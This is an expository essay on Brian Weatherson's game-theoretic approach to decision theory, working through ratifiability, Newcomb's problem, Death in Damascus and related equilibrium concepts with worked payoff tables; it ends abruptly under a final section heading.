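# Brian Weatherson's Gamified Decision Theory on Newcomb's Problem and Death in Damascus

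## What the theory is and the ideas it builds on

*Gamified Decision Theory* is a draft book by the philosopher Brian Weatherson about choices that someone else may already have predicted. Decision theory studies what it is rational to choose when the outcome also depends on facts the person choosing is unsure of. For half a century, philosophers have argued over cases in which one of those facts is a prediction of that person's choice. Weatherson treats such a case as a game between a person he calls Chooser and a predictor he calls Demon, and uses the equilibrium concepts of game theory to work out what a rational Chooser would do.

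Weatherson holds the Marshall M. Weinberg chair in philosophy at the University of Michigan. He received his doctorate from Monash University in 1998 and works mainly on knowledge, language and rational choice. His earlier books include *Normative Externalism* (2019), which argues that living up to the correct principles matters, rather than living up to one's own. The text of the draft was unavailable, so this account bases his views on his papers, chiefly *Games, Beliefs and Credences* (2016) and *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), and on two abstracts of *The End of Decision Theory*. The equilibrium calculations are original to this account unless attributed to him.

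### Valuing an option when someone has predicted it

Weatherson's 2016 paper contains a simple decision table. The chooser picks a row, the state of the world determines the column, and the numbers are utilities, which measure how much the chooser values each outcome. Weatherson doesn't explain what the two states are, but if we read them as predictions, the table becomes a small problem of the kind that interests him.

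| Payoff to Chooser | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks Up | 4 | 0 |
| Chooser picks Down | 1 | 1 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its column. If *p* is the probability that the Demon predicted Up, then Up has an expected utility of 4*p* and Down has an expected utility of 1, so Up is better when *p* is above one quarter. The table doesn't fix *p*, so Weatherson thinks the right choice is radically underdetermined. If the 0 were a 2, Up would be dominant, meaning that it would beat Down in both columns, and Chooser could ignore the probabilities.

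Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ over which probabilities to use. A follower of CDT uses the same probability that the Demon predicted Up for both rows, because the choice can't affect a prediction already made. A follower of EDT lets the probability vary by row, using the probability of each prediction given that one picks that row's option. Suppose the Demon is right nine times in ten, whatever people choose. On EDT, Up is then worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, and Down is worth 1. As the Demon's reliability approaches certainty, the EDT value of each option approaches its payoff when the prediction is correct, which is 4 for Up and 1 for Down.

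Weatherson defines CDT by a dominance principle: if the choice does not cause the prediction, and one option is better whatever the Demon has predicted, that option is the right one. Theories that share this principle can disagree about almost everything else, so he regards CDT as a family of views, whereas EDT is a single theory.

The causal calculation faces a difficulty, because an option that looks best at the start of deliberation may look bad by the end. Someone who trusts the Demon thinks a prediction of Up is about as likely as her picking Up, so her value for *p* changes as she makes up her mind. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* illustrates this with two boxes. Chooser thinks the white box is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar. Its expected value is $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But a reliable predictor filled the boxes,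 so anyone who settles on the white box learns that it almost certainly holds one dollar, while the black box holds a thousand.

Richard Jeffrey's remedy was to ask whether an option survives the news that one has chosen it. He called an option that does so ratifiable, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits him with thereby bringing an equilibrium concept into the theory of individual choice. Jeffrey had built his system to do without causal notions. By the early 1980s, though, as *Back to ratificationism?* recounts, adding ratifiability to CDT as a constraint was a popular response to cases like the boxes. In its causal form the test has three steps:

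1. Suppose that you have chosen the option, and revise the probabilities of the predictions accordingly.
2. Hold those revised probabilities fixed, and use them to calculate the expected value of every option.
3. Check that the option you supposed yourself to have chosen still comes out at least as good as the others.

The white box is not ratifiable, because given that one has chosen it, the comparison is roughly one dollar against a thousand. In the small table, with a very reliable Demon, both options are ratifiable, because Up beats Down by 4 to 1 if one has chosen Up, and Down beats Up by 1 to 0 if one has chosen Down. Ratificationism is the view that when some options are ratifiable, only those are rational. It cannot by itself decide between two ratifiable options, and it needs a supplement for unstable problems, in which becoming confident that one will choose any given option makes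 another look better.

### From a probability to a player

Weatherson's central move in *Games, Beliefs and Credences* is to keep the numbers in the table but have a second player, Column, choose between the columns. She earns 1 if she picks the second column and 0 if she picks the first, whatever the other player does. Both players know the payoffs and know each other to be rational. So Column will pick the second column, and the other player, foreseeing this, does best with the second row. The original problem had no answer, but the game has one even though no probabilities were supplied, because Weatherson says we solve for the probabilities in a game.

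The usual way to solve a game is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy can be pure, which means choosing one definite option, such as Up, or mixed, which means assigning probabilities to several options, such as one half each to Up and Down. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, but every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players can use mixed strategies.

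Textbooks tend to describe a mixed strategy as the use of a randomising device, such as a coin or die, to choose what to do. Weatherson prefers an interpretation he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which the probabilities describe what the players believe about one another. An ideally rational player has no reason to let a coin decide, and on this interpretation nobody needs to. An equilibrium is then a set of beliefs that rational players could hold about each other without any of them having reason to revise theirs. Which interpretation suits a person facing a predictor is disputed, and the question becomes pressing when no pure option is stable.

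Weatherson acknowledges that an equilibrium can give a player little guidance. In a game he calls Red-Green, two players each play a green or a red card, and both get a dollar unless both cards are red. If there is one rational opinion about how likely a player is to choose green, that probability is the same for both players, because they are in the same position. If it were below 1, green would be strictly better than red, and a rational player would be certain to choose green, which is a contradiction. So the probability must be 1. But against an opponent who is certain to play green, red also earns a dollar, so the player has no reason to prefer green. Weatherson concludes that green has probability 1, yet nobody is in a position to know that a rational player will choose it.

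### What the Demon wants

To turn a prediction problem into a game, we have to specify what the predictor wants. The simplest option is accuracy, where the Demon gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Weatherson used this payoff in 2016 for a player who wants her choice to match her opponent's. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, the Demon guesses how a coin landed and gets 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Weatherson states that he intends the Demon to be a rational player in the game theorist's sense. Adding the accuracy payoff to the small table gives the following game, with Chooser's number first in each cell.

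| | Demon predicts Up | Demon predicts Down |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks Up | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Chooser picks Down | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any cell where the prediction is wrong, the Demon gets 0 and could have got 1 by predicting correctly, so the cell is not an equilibrium. Every pure equilibrium must therefore pair an option with its correct prediction. If Chooser plays Up and the Demon predicts Up, for example, the Demon already gets the most it can. Chooser has no reason to switch as long as Up is at least as good as every alternative given that prediction. Here it is, since Up gives Chooser 4 and the alternative gives 1.

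That last comparison is the same as the ratifiability test. Chooser tests whether Up is ratifiable by supposing that they have chosen Up, becoming confident that the Demon predicted Up, and then comparing the options in that column. So, given a sufficiently reliable Demon, an option together with its correct prediction is a pure equilibrium exactly when the option is ratifiable. The same argument works with more than two options. In this game, both correctly predicted pairs are pure equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Chooser is equally likely to pick either option and the Demon predicts Up with probability one quarter. With those probabilities, both options have an expected value of 1 for Chooser, and both predictions have an expected value of one half for the Demon.

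Down is ratifiable only if the Demon is reliable enough. If the Demon is right only 70 percent of the time, a person who has settled on Down still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it predicted Up. Switching to Up is then worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so Down is no longer ratifiable. Yet Down with a prediction of Down remains an equilibrium of the game in the table, which doesn't allow for the Demon trying to predict correctly and failing. Weatherson stipulates a Demon of arbitrarily high accuracy. He prefers to allow it a tiny chance of error because he worries that a predictor that can't fail comes too close to backwards causation.

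Giving the Demon a different motive changes the game. Wolpert and Benford, in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009), observe that much of the literature had already treated Newcomb's problem as a game so that the predictor could act as an antagonist. One way to do this is to give the predictor the negative of the chooser's utility. With the small table, such a Demon would predict Down if there were any chance of Chooser picking Up, and Chooser would then do better by picking Down for the safe 1. Chooser therefore picks Down in every equilibrium and can't get the payoff of 4, which is still possible when the Demon cares only about being right.

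The choice of Nash equilibrium is not neutral between CDT and EDT either. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) suggests why. Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player looks for something better, just as a causal decision theorist holds the prediction fixed. The paper also describes another kind of rationality, on which prediction and decision remain correlated. The order of moves has a similar effect. If the Demon could watch the choice and then "predict" it, Chooser would face only the cells with correct predictions and would compare 4 with 1, as a follower of EDT does. A committed evidentialist can fairly complain that a game with a fixed, unseen prediction favors CDT from the start. The natural reply is that the prediction problems put the Demon's move in the past, where the choice cannot affect it.

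### Earlier links between ratifiability and games

Other philosophers had connected ratifiable options with equilibria before Weatherson. William Harper argued in 1986 that ratifiability is best understood as stability of choice within CDT, and that only ratifiable options are admissible. He accepted that in many situations only a mixed strategy is ratifiable, but thought this no more of a defect than the need for mixed strategies in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Brian Skyrms described a "mean demon" case in 1982 that, according to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, has the same form as Death in Damascus, the standard unstable problem. He later studied deliberation as a process that changes the deliberator's own probabilities, and applied this work to games. Frank Arntzenius developed a "deliberational" decision theory in 2008 to escape instability,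 and discussed its connection with game theory.

Harper's and Skyrms's work mostly applied decision theory to games, using a theory of individual choice to explain what players do. Weatherson's papers instead apply game theory to individual decisions. They treat the predictor as a player with a payoff, beliefs, and a way of revising those beliefs on seeing what Chooser does, rather than as a source of probabilities. This adds little in a one-step problem with two options, since ratifiability already picks out the same pure solutions. It adds more when the problem has stages. In his 2024 paper, the Demon sees a move by Chooser before it acts, so the analysis has to specify what the Demon would infer from that move and what it would do if the move surprised it. Economists have studied such questions for decades as part of the theory of signalling games, but a decision table alone can't represent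 them.

### What a verdict is supposed to tell us

In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson denies that decision theory gives advice. In his view it describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, and its value lies in helping to explain real behaviour. In the abstract of a March 2024 talk with the same title, he describes this decider as a person with our information and preferences but without our computational limits. On this view, to call an option rational is to say that such a person would take it, which leaves open whether you should take it too.

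Weatherson's paper *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* has a good example of an equilibrium that helps explain real behaviour. Oil firms bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico made large profits, on average, on tracts next to ones they already held, and roughly nothing on other tracts. The economists Hendricks and Porter explained this with a two-player auction for a prize worth *x*, a number between 0 and 1. One bidder knows *x*, and the other knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. In the single Nash equilibrium, the informed bidder offers *x*/2 and the uninformed one bids at random between 0 and one half. The informed bidder then wins with probability *x* and gains *x*/2 when it wins, for an expected profit of *x*²/2, while the uninformed bidder breaks even on average. The uninformed firms still have to bid, because otherwise their rivals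 could win by bidding a penny. No real firm knows the exact value of a tract or is perfectly rational, but the explanation still holds if these differences from the model are too small to affect what it is meant to explain.

The obvious objection is that people consult decision theory to find out what to do. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak's (2009) review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, lists guidance first among the theory's uses, ahead of assessing, predicting and explaining other people's decisions. Schwarz instead wants an instruction for building an ideal agent, and adds that it should still yield a choice when no option is ratifiable.

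Weatherson replies that it would be unwise for us to imitate the ideal decider, because much of what such a decider does makes sense only because it is so unlike us. In *Ties*, a chapter of his book on knowledge, Weatherson (2024) gives the example of a man buying chickpeas. No two cans on the shelf have exactly the same expected utility, since one is slightly easier to reach and another has a faded label that very slightly raises the chance that it is old. Someone who could calculate without any time or effort would find the best can and take it. A real shopper who tried this would lose more in time and effort than he gained from a better can, and so would predictably end up worse off. He should ignore such tiny risks and take any can that looks sound. So Weatherson does have views about how limited people should choose, but he gets them from a theory that takes into account the time and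 effort of thinking.

The reply is persuasive about chickpeas but has less force against the prediction puzzles, where the arithmetic takes a few seconds and the disagreement is over which calculation to do. A person who can work out both 3.6 and 4*p* has enough computing power, and would still like to know which of the two should guide her. Weatherson allows that, for the purpose of explanation, the differences between us and the ideal decider are sometimes small enough to ignore. If they are that small in a problem that fits in a two-by-two table, it is hard to see why the ideal decider's choice should not also count as advice.

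## Newcomb's problem as a game against a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known prediction problem in 1960. Chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The night before, a Demon scanned her brain and predicted what she would do. If it predicted one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box, and if it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. Chooser knows all this, and she knows that the Demon has almost always been right about other people. She wants as much money as she can get. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, philosophers have debated what she should do for over 50 years and are nowhere near a consensus.

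### Solving the game

In *Interests, Evidence and Games*, Weatherson (2018) writes the problem as a game in which the Demon is again rewarded only for accuracy. In the table below, Chooser's payoffs are in dollars.

| | Demon predicts one-boxing | Demon predicts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes one box | 1,000,000, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | 1,001,000, 0 | 1,000, 1 |

Each player cares only about their own return, so the Demon isn't trying to minimize Chooser's winnings. It is just as happy to correctly predict one-boxing, which gives Chooser the million, as to correctly predict two-boxing.

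Two-boxing is dominant for Chooser, because it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the Demon has predicted. The Demon has no dominant option, because the right prediction depends on what Chooser does. But it knows the payoffs and that Chooser is rational, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. Chooser takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Mixed strategies add no further equilibrium, because one-boxing with probability p lowers Chooser's expected payoff by $1,000 times p.

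For this argument to work, Chooser doesn't need any opinion about the Demon, and the Demon needs only to believe that Chooser will not pass up a dominant option. The Demon doesn't even need the brain scan, because if it faced only ideally rational people, it could predict them all correctly by leaving every box empty.

Weatherson describes the equilibrium as one way to motivate the views that the game is possible and that the rational move is to take both boxes. It supports the first view well, because the game's predictor is reliable without having strange powers. But the Demon in the original story also recognises and rewards one-boxers, and in equilibrium there are none. The game therefore leaves out the part of the Demon's record that most impresses people who would take one box.

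### How the theories compare

A follower of CDT takes both boxes. If *p* is the probability that the Demon predicted one-boxing, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Treating the problem as a game also sets *p* to zero in equilibrium, so a causal decision theorist who accepts the equilibrium should expect only $1,000.

Two-boxing is also the only ratifiable option, however accurate the Demon is. Someone who supposes that she has chosen one box becomes confident that the million is there, and sees that taking both would pay $1,000 more. Someone who supposes that she has chosen both becomes confident that the opaque box is empty, and still prefers $1,000 to nothing. Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, says that the equilibrium is unique because nothing else is ratifiable for both players, which is similar to the reason two-boxers give. Chooser would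 gain by switching if she takes one box and the Demon has predicted it, and the Demon would gain by switching whenever it has predicted wrongly.

EDT gives the opposite verdict whenever the Demon predicts noticeably better than a coin toss. Let *r* be the probability that the Demon is right, and suppose it is the same for both options.

- One-boxing is worth *r* × 1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth *r* × 1,000 + (1 − *r*) × 1,001,000, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*.

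One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000*r* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when *r* is greater than 0.5005. If the Demon is 95 percent accurate, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000.

The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure amount. EDT recommends one-boxing if the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A good overall record doesn't guarantee this difference. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take one box and the Demon puts the million in every time. The Demon is right 99 percent of the time, but a person's choice is no evidence about what is in the box, so a follower of EDT would take both.

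### A Demon that cannot be wrong

The calculation also works with *r* equal to 1, but the causal argument is then harder to state. If the Demon cannot be wrong, two of the four cells in the table are impossible, and the dominance argument uses both. For example, it compares the $1,000,000 that a one-boxer gets with the $1,001,000 she would have got by taking both boxes, an amount no one could ever get. A prediction that had to match the choice would also look suspiciously like an effect of the choice.

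Weatherson prefers to allow the Demon a small probability of error, ε, because of the worry about backwards causation. A small ε doesn't change what EDT or CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. For a follower of EDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000ε and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000(1 − ε), so one-boxing is still better as long as ε is below 0.4995. For a follower of CDT, two-boxing is still $1,000 better whatever ε is.

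A small error rate may not remove the suspicion of backwards causation. If we met a Demon that was wrong once in a million times, we would wonder about backwards causation almost as much as if it were never wrong. The stipulation that the choice doesn't affect the prediction rules out backwards causation. The error rate only keeps all four cells possible, which the causal comparison requires.

### Who moves first

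The result depends on the Demon acting before it can see the choice. Suppose instead that Chooser announces her choice and the Demon then fills the box, still wanting its "prediction" to be correct. Game theorists solve games with a visible order of moves by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. The Demon will match whatever it sees, so Chooser gets $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both, and she therefore takes one.

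Nash equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee this result. If the Demon plans to leave the box empty whatever it sees, Chooser does best by taking both boxes. The Demon's prediction is then correct, so neither player gains by changing strategy. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because a Demon that had just watched someone take one box would have no reason to carry out the plan.

We can also reverse the order, so that the Demon fills the box and Chooser looks inside before choosing. She then takes both boxes whether or not she sees a million, and the Demon, foreseeing this, leaves the box empty. CDT and EDT agree about both versions in which the first move is visible.

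| | Choice on CDT | Choice on EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser sees the contents before choosing | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Neither player sees the other's move | Both boxes | One box |
| The Demon sees the choice before filling the box | One box | One box |

So the dispute is over which visible version the hidden one resembles. For a causal decision theorist, the money is already in the box or not, and looking would only tell her which. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this with the example of a friend who has seen the contents and agreed to signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "both" whatever is in the box, so Chooser can follow the advice without waiting for it. For an evidentialist, a very reliable prediction is as good as an observation, and it shouldn't matter that the prediction was made before the choice.

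EDT has an awkward consequence, which the textbook sets as an exercise. The Demon threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless Chooser pays 100,000. If Chooser follows EDT, she knows she will take both boxes once she sees the contents. With a Demon that is 95 percent accurate, that prospect is worth 51,000 to her, while paying and then taking one box is worth 850,000. So she pays to avoid learning the fact she most wants to know, even though learning it could not change what is in the box. This is odd, even if she can reply that people who pay usually end up with far more money.

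None of this comes from the equilibrium itself. The game mostly assumes the causal view rather than arguing for it, because the first step of the solution compares the rows with the column held fixed, and an evidentialist rejects that comparison. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out in its chapter on games that games need no new decision theory, since a player should maximise expected utility there as anywhere else. An evidentialist can therefore accept Weatherson's table, apply her own rule to it and take one box. Weatherson's phrase "one way of motivating" two-boxing is about as strong a claim as the game can support.

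The game makes it harder to treat Newcomb's problem as an isolated case, because the same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the textbook's version, two suspects each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing is dominant. But if you think your partner is 80 percent likely to do whatever you do, EDT tells you to stay silent, because the expected sentence is 4 years if you confess and 2.4 if you don't. Silence is better whenever the probability of a match is above two thirds. An evidentialist who takes one box has to accept this conclusion too, and many would gladly accept it.

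### An equilibrium concept that allows cooperation

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn is among those who think cooperation must at least be rationally possible. Standard theory implies that fully rational players will defect in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), Spohn regards this as refuting the theory. He defended two-boxing from 1978 until he changed his mind.

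Weatherson challenges Nash equilibrium's assumption that the players' choices are probabilistically independent. Robert Aumann had already relaxed this assumption with correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device picks a pair of choices, each player learns only their own part, and neither gains by disobeying. But a player who considers disobeying still treats the other's behaviour as fixed, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

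Spohn instead compares options by their expected utility conditional on the player taking them. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' choices in which every option a player takes with positive probability has the highest such expected utility. Conditional probabilities are undefined for options with probability zero, so he treats such a distribution as the limit of others that give every pair of choices positive probability.

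In Spohn's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player who cooperated gets 0. Suppose each cooperates half the time, and their choices match three times in four. Given that you cooperate, your partner cooperates with probability ¾, so you can expect 1.5. Given that you defect, your partner cooperates with probability ¼, so you can expect ¾ + ¾, which is also 1.5. Neither option is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It belongs to a family that runs from joint defection, where each player gets 1, to joint cooperation, where each gets 2. No dependency equilibrium gives either player more than joint cooperation does.

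Under the same definition, correctly predicted one-boxing is an equilibrium in Newcomb's problem. If two-boxing would almost certainly have been predicted, Chooser compares $1,000,000 with about $1,000, and the Demon already gets its highest payoff. But correctly predicted two-boxing is also an equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So Spohn's concept permits one-boxing without requiring it, and the game no longer has the unique solution it has in Weatherson's analysis, even though the table and payoffs are the same.

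One objection is that each choice can depend on the other only if each causes the other, which is impossible. Spohn replies that the dependence may come from a common cause. If we leave a common cause out of a causal model, one of its effects can look like a cause of another. In Newcomb's problem, the omitted cause could be Chooser's state of mind while deciding, which causes both her action and the Demon's prediction. Spohn thinks that once Chooser includes this state in her model of the situation, one-boxing can be rational even within causal decision theory.

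Most causal decision theorists would accept the common cause and still take both boxes. They usually make the point with a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking in such a case has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, although smoking does no harm and the person enjoys it. Abstaining would be pointless, because it would not remove the gene. Spohn needs Newcomb's problem to be different, and it may be, since a person's reasons are more open to her reflection than her genes are. But the prediction has already been made when she reflects, so he still has to explain how reflecting could make a difference to it.

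Even an orthodox causal decision theorist could have reason to take one box if the Demon predicts by running a perfect simulation of Chooser, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the person with the boxes. If she is the simulation, her choice happens before the Demon fills the box and determines what goes in. Let *s* be her probability of being the simulation, and suppose that either way she cares only about how much the real person gets. One-boxing then gains 1,000,000*s* and costs 1,000(1 − *s*), so it is better if *s* is above 1 in 1,001. A Demon that made equally good predictions from a gene would give her no such reason, but the accuracy payoff in Weatherson's table is the same for both Demons.

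## Death in Damascus, where no single option is stable

In Newcomb's problem, Chooser can ignore the prediction because taking both boxes pays more either way. In Death in Damascus, she has no option that is better whatever the prediction. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the story in 1978, in the paper that introduced causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* traces versions of the tale to the ninth century.

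Gibbard and Harper made this a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. A person dies if the book names the city he is in on the day, and otherwise survives. Chooser, in the man's place, can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Whichever city she supposes she has decided on, she becomes confident that the book names it, and the other city looks safer. So neither choice is ratifiable.

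### Solving the game

Let survival be worth 100 to Chooser and death 0, and let Death get 1 for a correct prediction.

| | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser stays in Damascus | 0, 1 | 100, 0 |
| Chooser goes to Aleppo | 100, 0 | 0, 1 |

No cell in the payoff table is an equilibrium, because Chooser would gain by switching cities when Death is right, and Death would gain by switching his prediction when he is wrong. Any equilibrium must therefore involve mixed strategies. If Chooser were more likely to stay in Damascus than to go to Aleppo, Death would predict Damascus, and she would then do better to leave for certain. If she were more likely to leave, he would predict Aleppo, and she would do better to stay. So she must be equally likely to do either, and by similar reasoning Death must be equally likely to predict either. Chooser's expected payoff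 in this equilibrium is 50.

The problem becomes uneven if travel costs something, as in a version that Reed Richter published in 1984. Suppose the camel costs Chooser 10.

| | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser stays in Damascus | 0, 1 | 100, 0 |
| Chooser goes to Aleppo | 90, 0 | −10, 1 |

There is still no pure equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability that Death predicts Damascus.

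- Staying is worth 100(1 − *q*).
- Leaving is worth 90*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 100*q* − 10.

Chooser is willing to mix only if the two cities are worth the same to her. This happens when *q* is 0.55, and each city is then worth 45. Death is willing to mix only if his two predictions are equally likely to be right, so Chooser must again stay with probability one half.

Changing the price of the camel changes Death's probabilities but not Chooser's. If we raise it to 40, Death predicts Damascus with probability 0.7 and Chooser's expected payoff is only 30, but she still travels half the time. Chooser's probabilities depend instead on Death's rewards. If he gets 3 for correctly predicting Aleppo and still gets 1 for Damascus, Chooser has to stay three quarters of the time to keep him indifferent, even though her own payoffs haven't changed.

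Game theorists are used to this, but it is an odd account of one person's reasons. In the game, the price of the camel makes no difference until it passes 100, though we would expect a higher price to make her less keen to travel. Above 100, even a successful escape is worth less to her than dying in Damascus, so staying is dominant.

### Verdicts when the camel costs 10

Suppose Death is 90 percent accurate about people in either city. A simple version of CDT uses Chooser's current value of *q*, so she should stay if it is below 0.55 and leave if it is above. If she starts out thinking the book is equally likely to name either city, staying is worth 50 and leaving 40, so she leans towards Damascus. By the time she is sure of staying, *q* has risen to 0.9, and staying is worth 10 and leaving 80. Armendt defends this version because he thinks Chooser should judge her options by the beliefs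 she has at the time, and a theory is not at fault if its verdict changes when they do.

On EDT, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0. Making Death less accurate raises both numbers by the same amount, so a follower of EDT stays however accurate Death is, as long as his accuracy is the same for both cities. Death will probably find her in either city, and staying saves her the fare. Simon Huttegger developed a theory of deliberation that brings EDT and CDT into agreement about Newcomb problems. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) extended the theory to unstable problems and found that it gives no resolute answer to them.

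Ratificationism rules out both cities if Death's predictions are more than 55% accurate. If Chooser stays, leaving is better whenever Death's accuracy is above 0.55, and if she leaves, staying is better whenever it is above 0.45. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), a reply to Harper, Paul Weirich argues that an unratifiable option can still be rational if the option that looks better once one has chosen it is also unratifiable. On that view, staying in Damascus could be rational, but so could going to Aleppo, and Chooser would have to use the fare to decide between them.

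James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both have Chooser keep deliberating. Each time one city looks better, she becomes more confident that she will choose it, revises *q* and compares the cities again. If *c* is her confidence that she will stay, *q* is 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*).

| Confidence that she will stay | Probability that Death predicted Damascus | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
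| 0.4 | 0.42 | 58 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5625 | 0.55 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 34 | 56 |

When her confidence that she will stay is below 0.5625, she has reason to raise it, and when it is above 0.5625, she has reason to lower it. She may overshoot, but if she adjusts by ever smaller amounts, she will settle at 0.5625. The cities are then tied, and on Joyce's account she may pick either.

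This balanced belief differs from the mixed strategy in the game. Chooser is 0.5625 confident that she will stay, but in equilibrium she stays with probability 0.5. The equilibrium probability depends on Death's payoffs, while her balanced confidence depends on her own payoffs and Death's accuracy. Both numbers are 0.5 in the even version, which makes the two methods look more alike than they are.

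Some causal decision theorists choose between the cities. Dmitri Gallow, in a comment on Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria*, says that one should take the option that gives the best news about how much it improves on the alternatives. If Chooser stays, she learns that she is probably doing 70 worse than if she had left (10 against 80). If she leaves, she learns that she is doing 90 worse than if she had stayed (0 against 90). By Gallow's rule, she should stay.

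Intuition may also favor staying, and a similar intuition is much stronger in Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that both causes murder attempts and ruins their aim. She doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she would hit. Shooting has positive expected value if she is more than 50 percent confident that she would hit, which she is at the start. Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for her to shoot, and concludes that CDT is false.

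Armendt replies that Egan applies an early verdict to a later state of belief. Once Mary is inclined to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and CDT then recommends refraining. This answers the charge that CDT recommends shooting even when she expects to miss. It doesn't explain why refraining seems to be the only rational choice, because if she becomes confident that she will refrain, shooting looks good again. Joyce's method also leads to a tie here, so he has to permit shooting. Treating the case as a game doesn't explain the intuition either. If we pretend that the lesion is a player that gets 1 for being present in shooters and absent in everyone else, Mary shoots half the time in equilibrium.

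### Randomising or being unsure

Harper would advise the man in Damascus to toss a coin, since an even mixture of the two cities is ratifiable and neither city alone is. Weirich imagined a Death who finds out about anyone who randomises and comes for them wherever they are. Armendt calls such penalties for randomising a restriction imposed from outside, but he also warns against solving a problem by adding options to it.

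Even if coins are allowed, it is hard to say why Chooser should keep to the odds. When *q* is 0.55, she expects 45 from staying, from leaving and from every mixture of the two. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls a strategy like the even mixture weakly self-ratifying. If she knows she is adopting it, she will think that nothing else has better prospects, but that everything else has equally good ones. He finds it strange that a theory should single out one mixture for her to adopt.

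The even mixture has the advantage of giving Chooser an expected 45 whatever Death has predicted. If she stays with probability 0.6 instead and Death has predicted Damascus, she can expect only 36. This would matter to someone with no settled opinion about what Death predicted, but in equilibrium Chooser has one, and given that opinion the change doesn't lower her expected payoff. She could worry that Death would have foreseen the change and adjusted his prediction. Gibbard thinks that this confuses two conditionals. She can accept that if she *is* going to adopt a strategy, Death expects it, but she can't infer that if she *were* to adopt another, he would have expected that one. Someone who makes this inference acts as if she moved first and her opponent watched. If both drivers in a game of chicken did this, they would drive straight into each other.

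Gibbard tentatively suggests treating the probabilities as beliefs, as Weatherson does following Stalnaker. If Dick and Jane play a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, Dick only needs the right probabilities for what Jane will do. He can have them if he doesn't know whether he is facing a Jane who will do one thing or a Jane who will do the other. In Death in Damascus, the one half measures Death's uncertainty about what Chooser will do, and the 0.55 measures Chooser's uncertainty about what Death will do. Chooser may then go to either city.

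Weatherson gives no verdict on Death in Damascus in his 2024 paper, but he would presumably also let the agent choose either option. He can accept this more easily than most because he doesn't think decision theory aims to give advice. Schwarz, who wants instructions for building an ideal agent, objects that a theory of what to believe about one's choice doesn't explain how that belief leads to an act.

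The belief interpretation also needs a second player to hold the beliefs. Gibbard describes a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. Smoking is then a sign that it is dangerous, and abstaining is a sign that it would have been safe. Some probability of smoking is weakly self-ratifying here as well, but there is no second player with beliefs about the smoker, just as there is none in the case of Mary's lesion. Gibbard says he isn't sure what to say about this case and wonders whether it has an ideally rational choice.

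### A predictor who is right half the time

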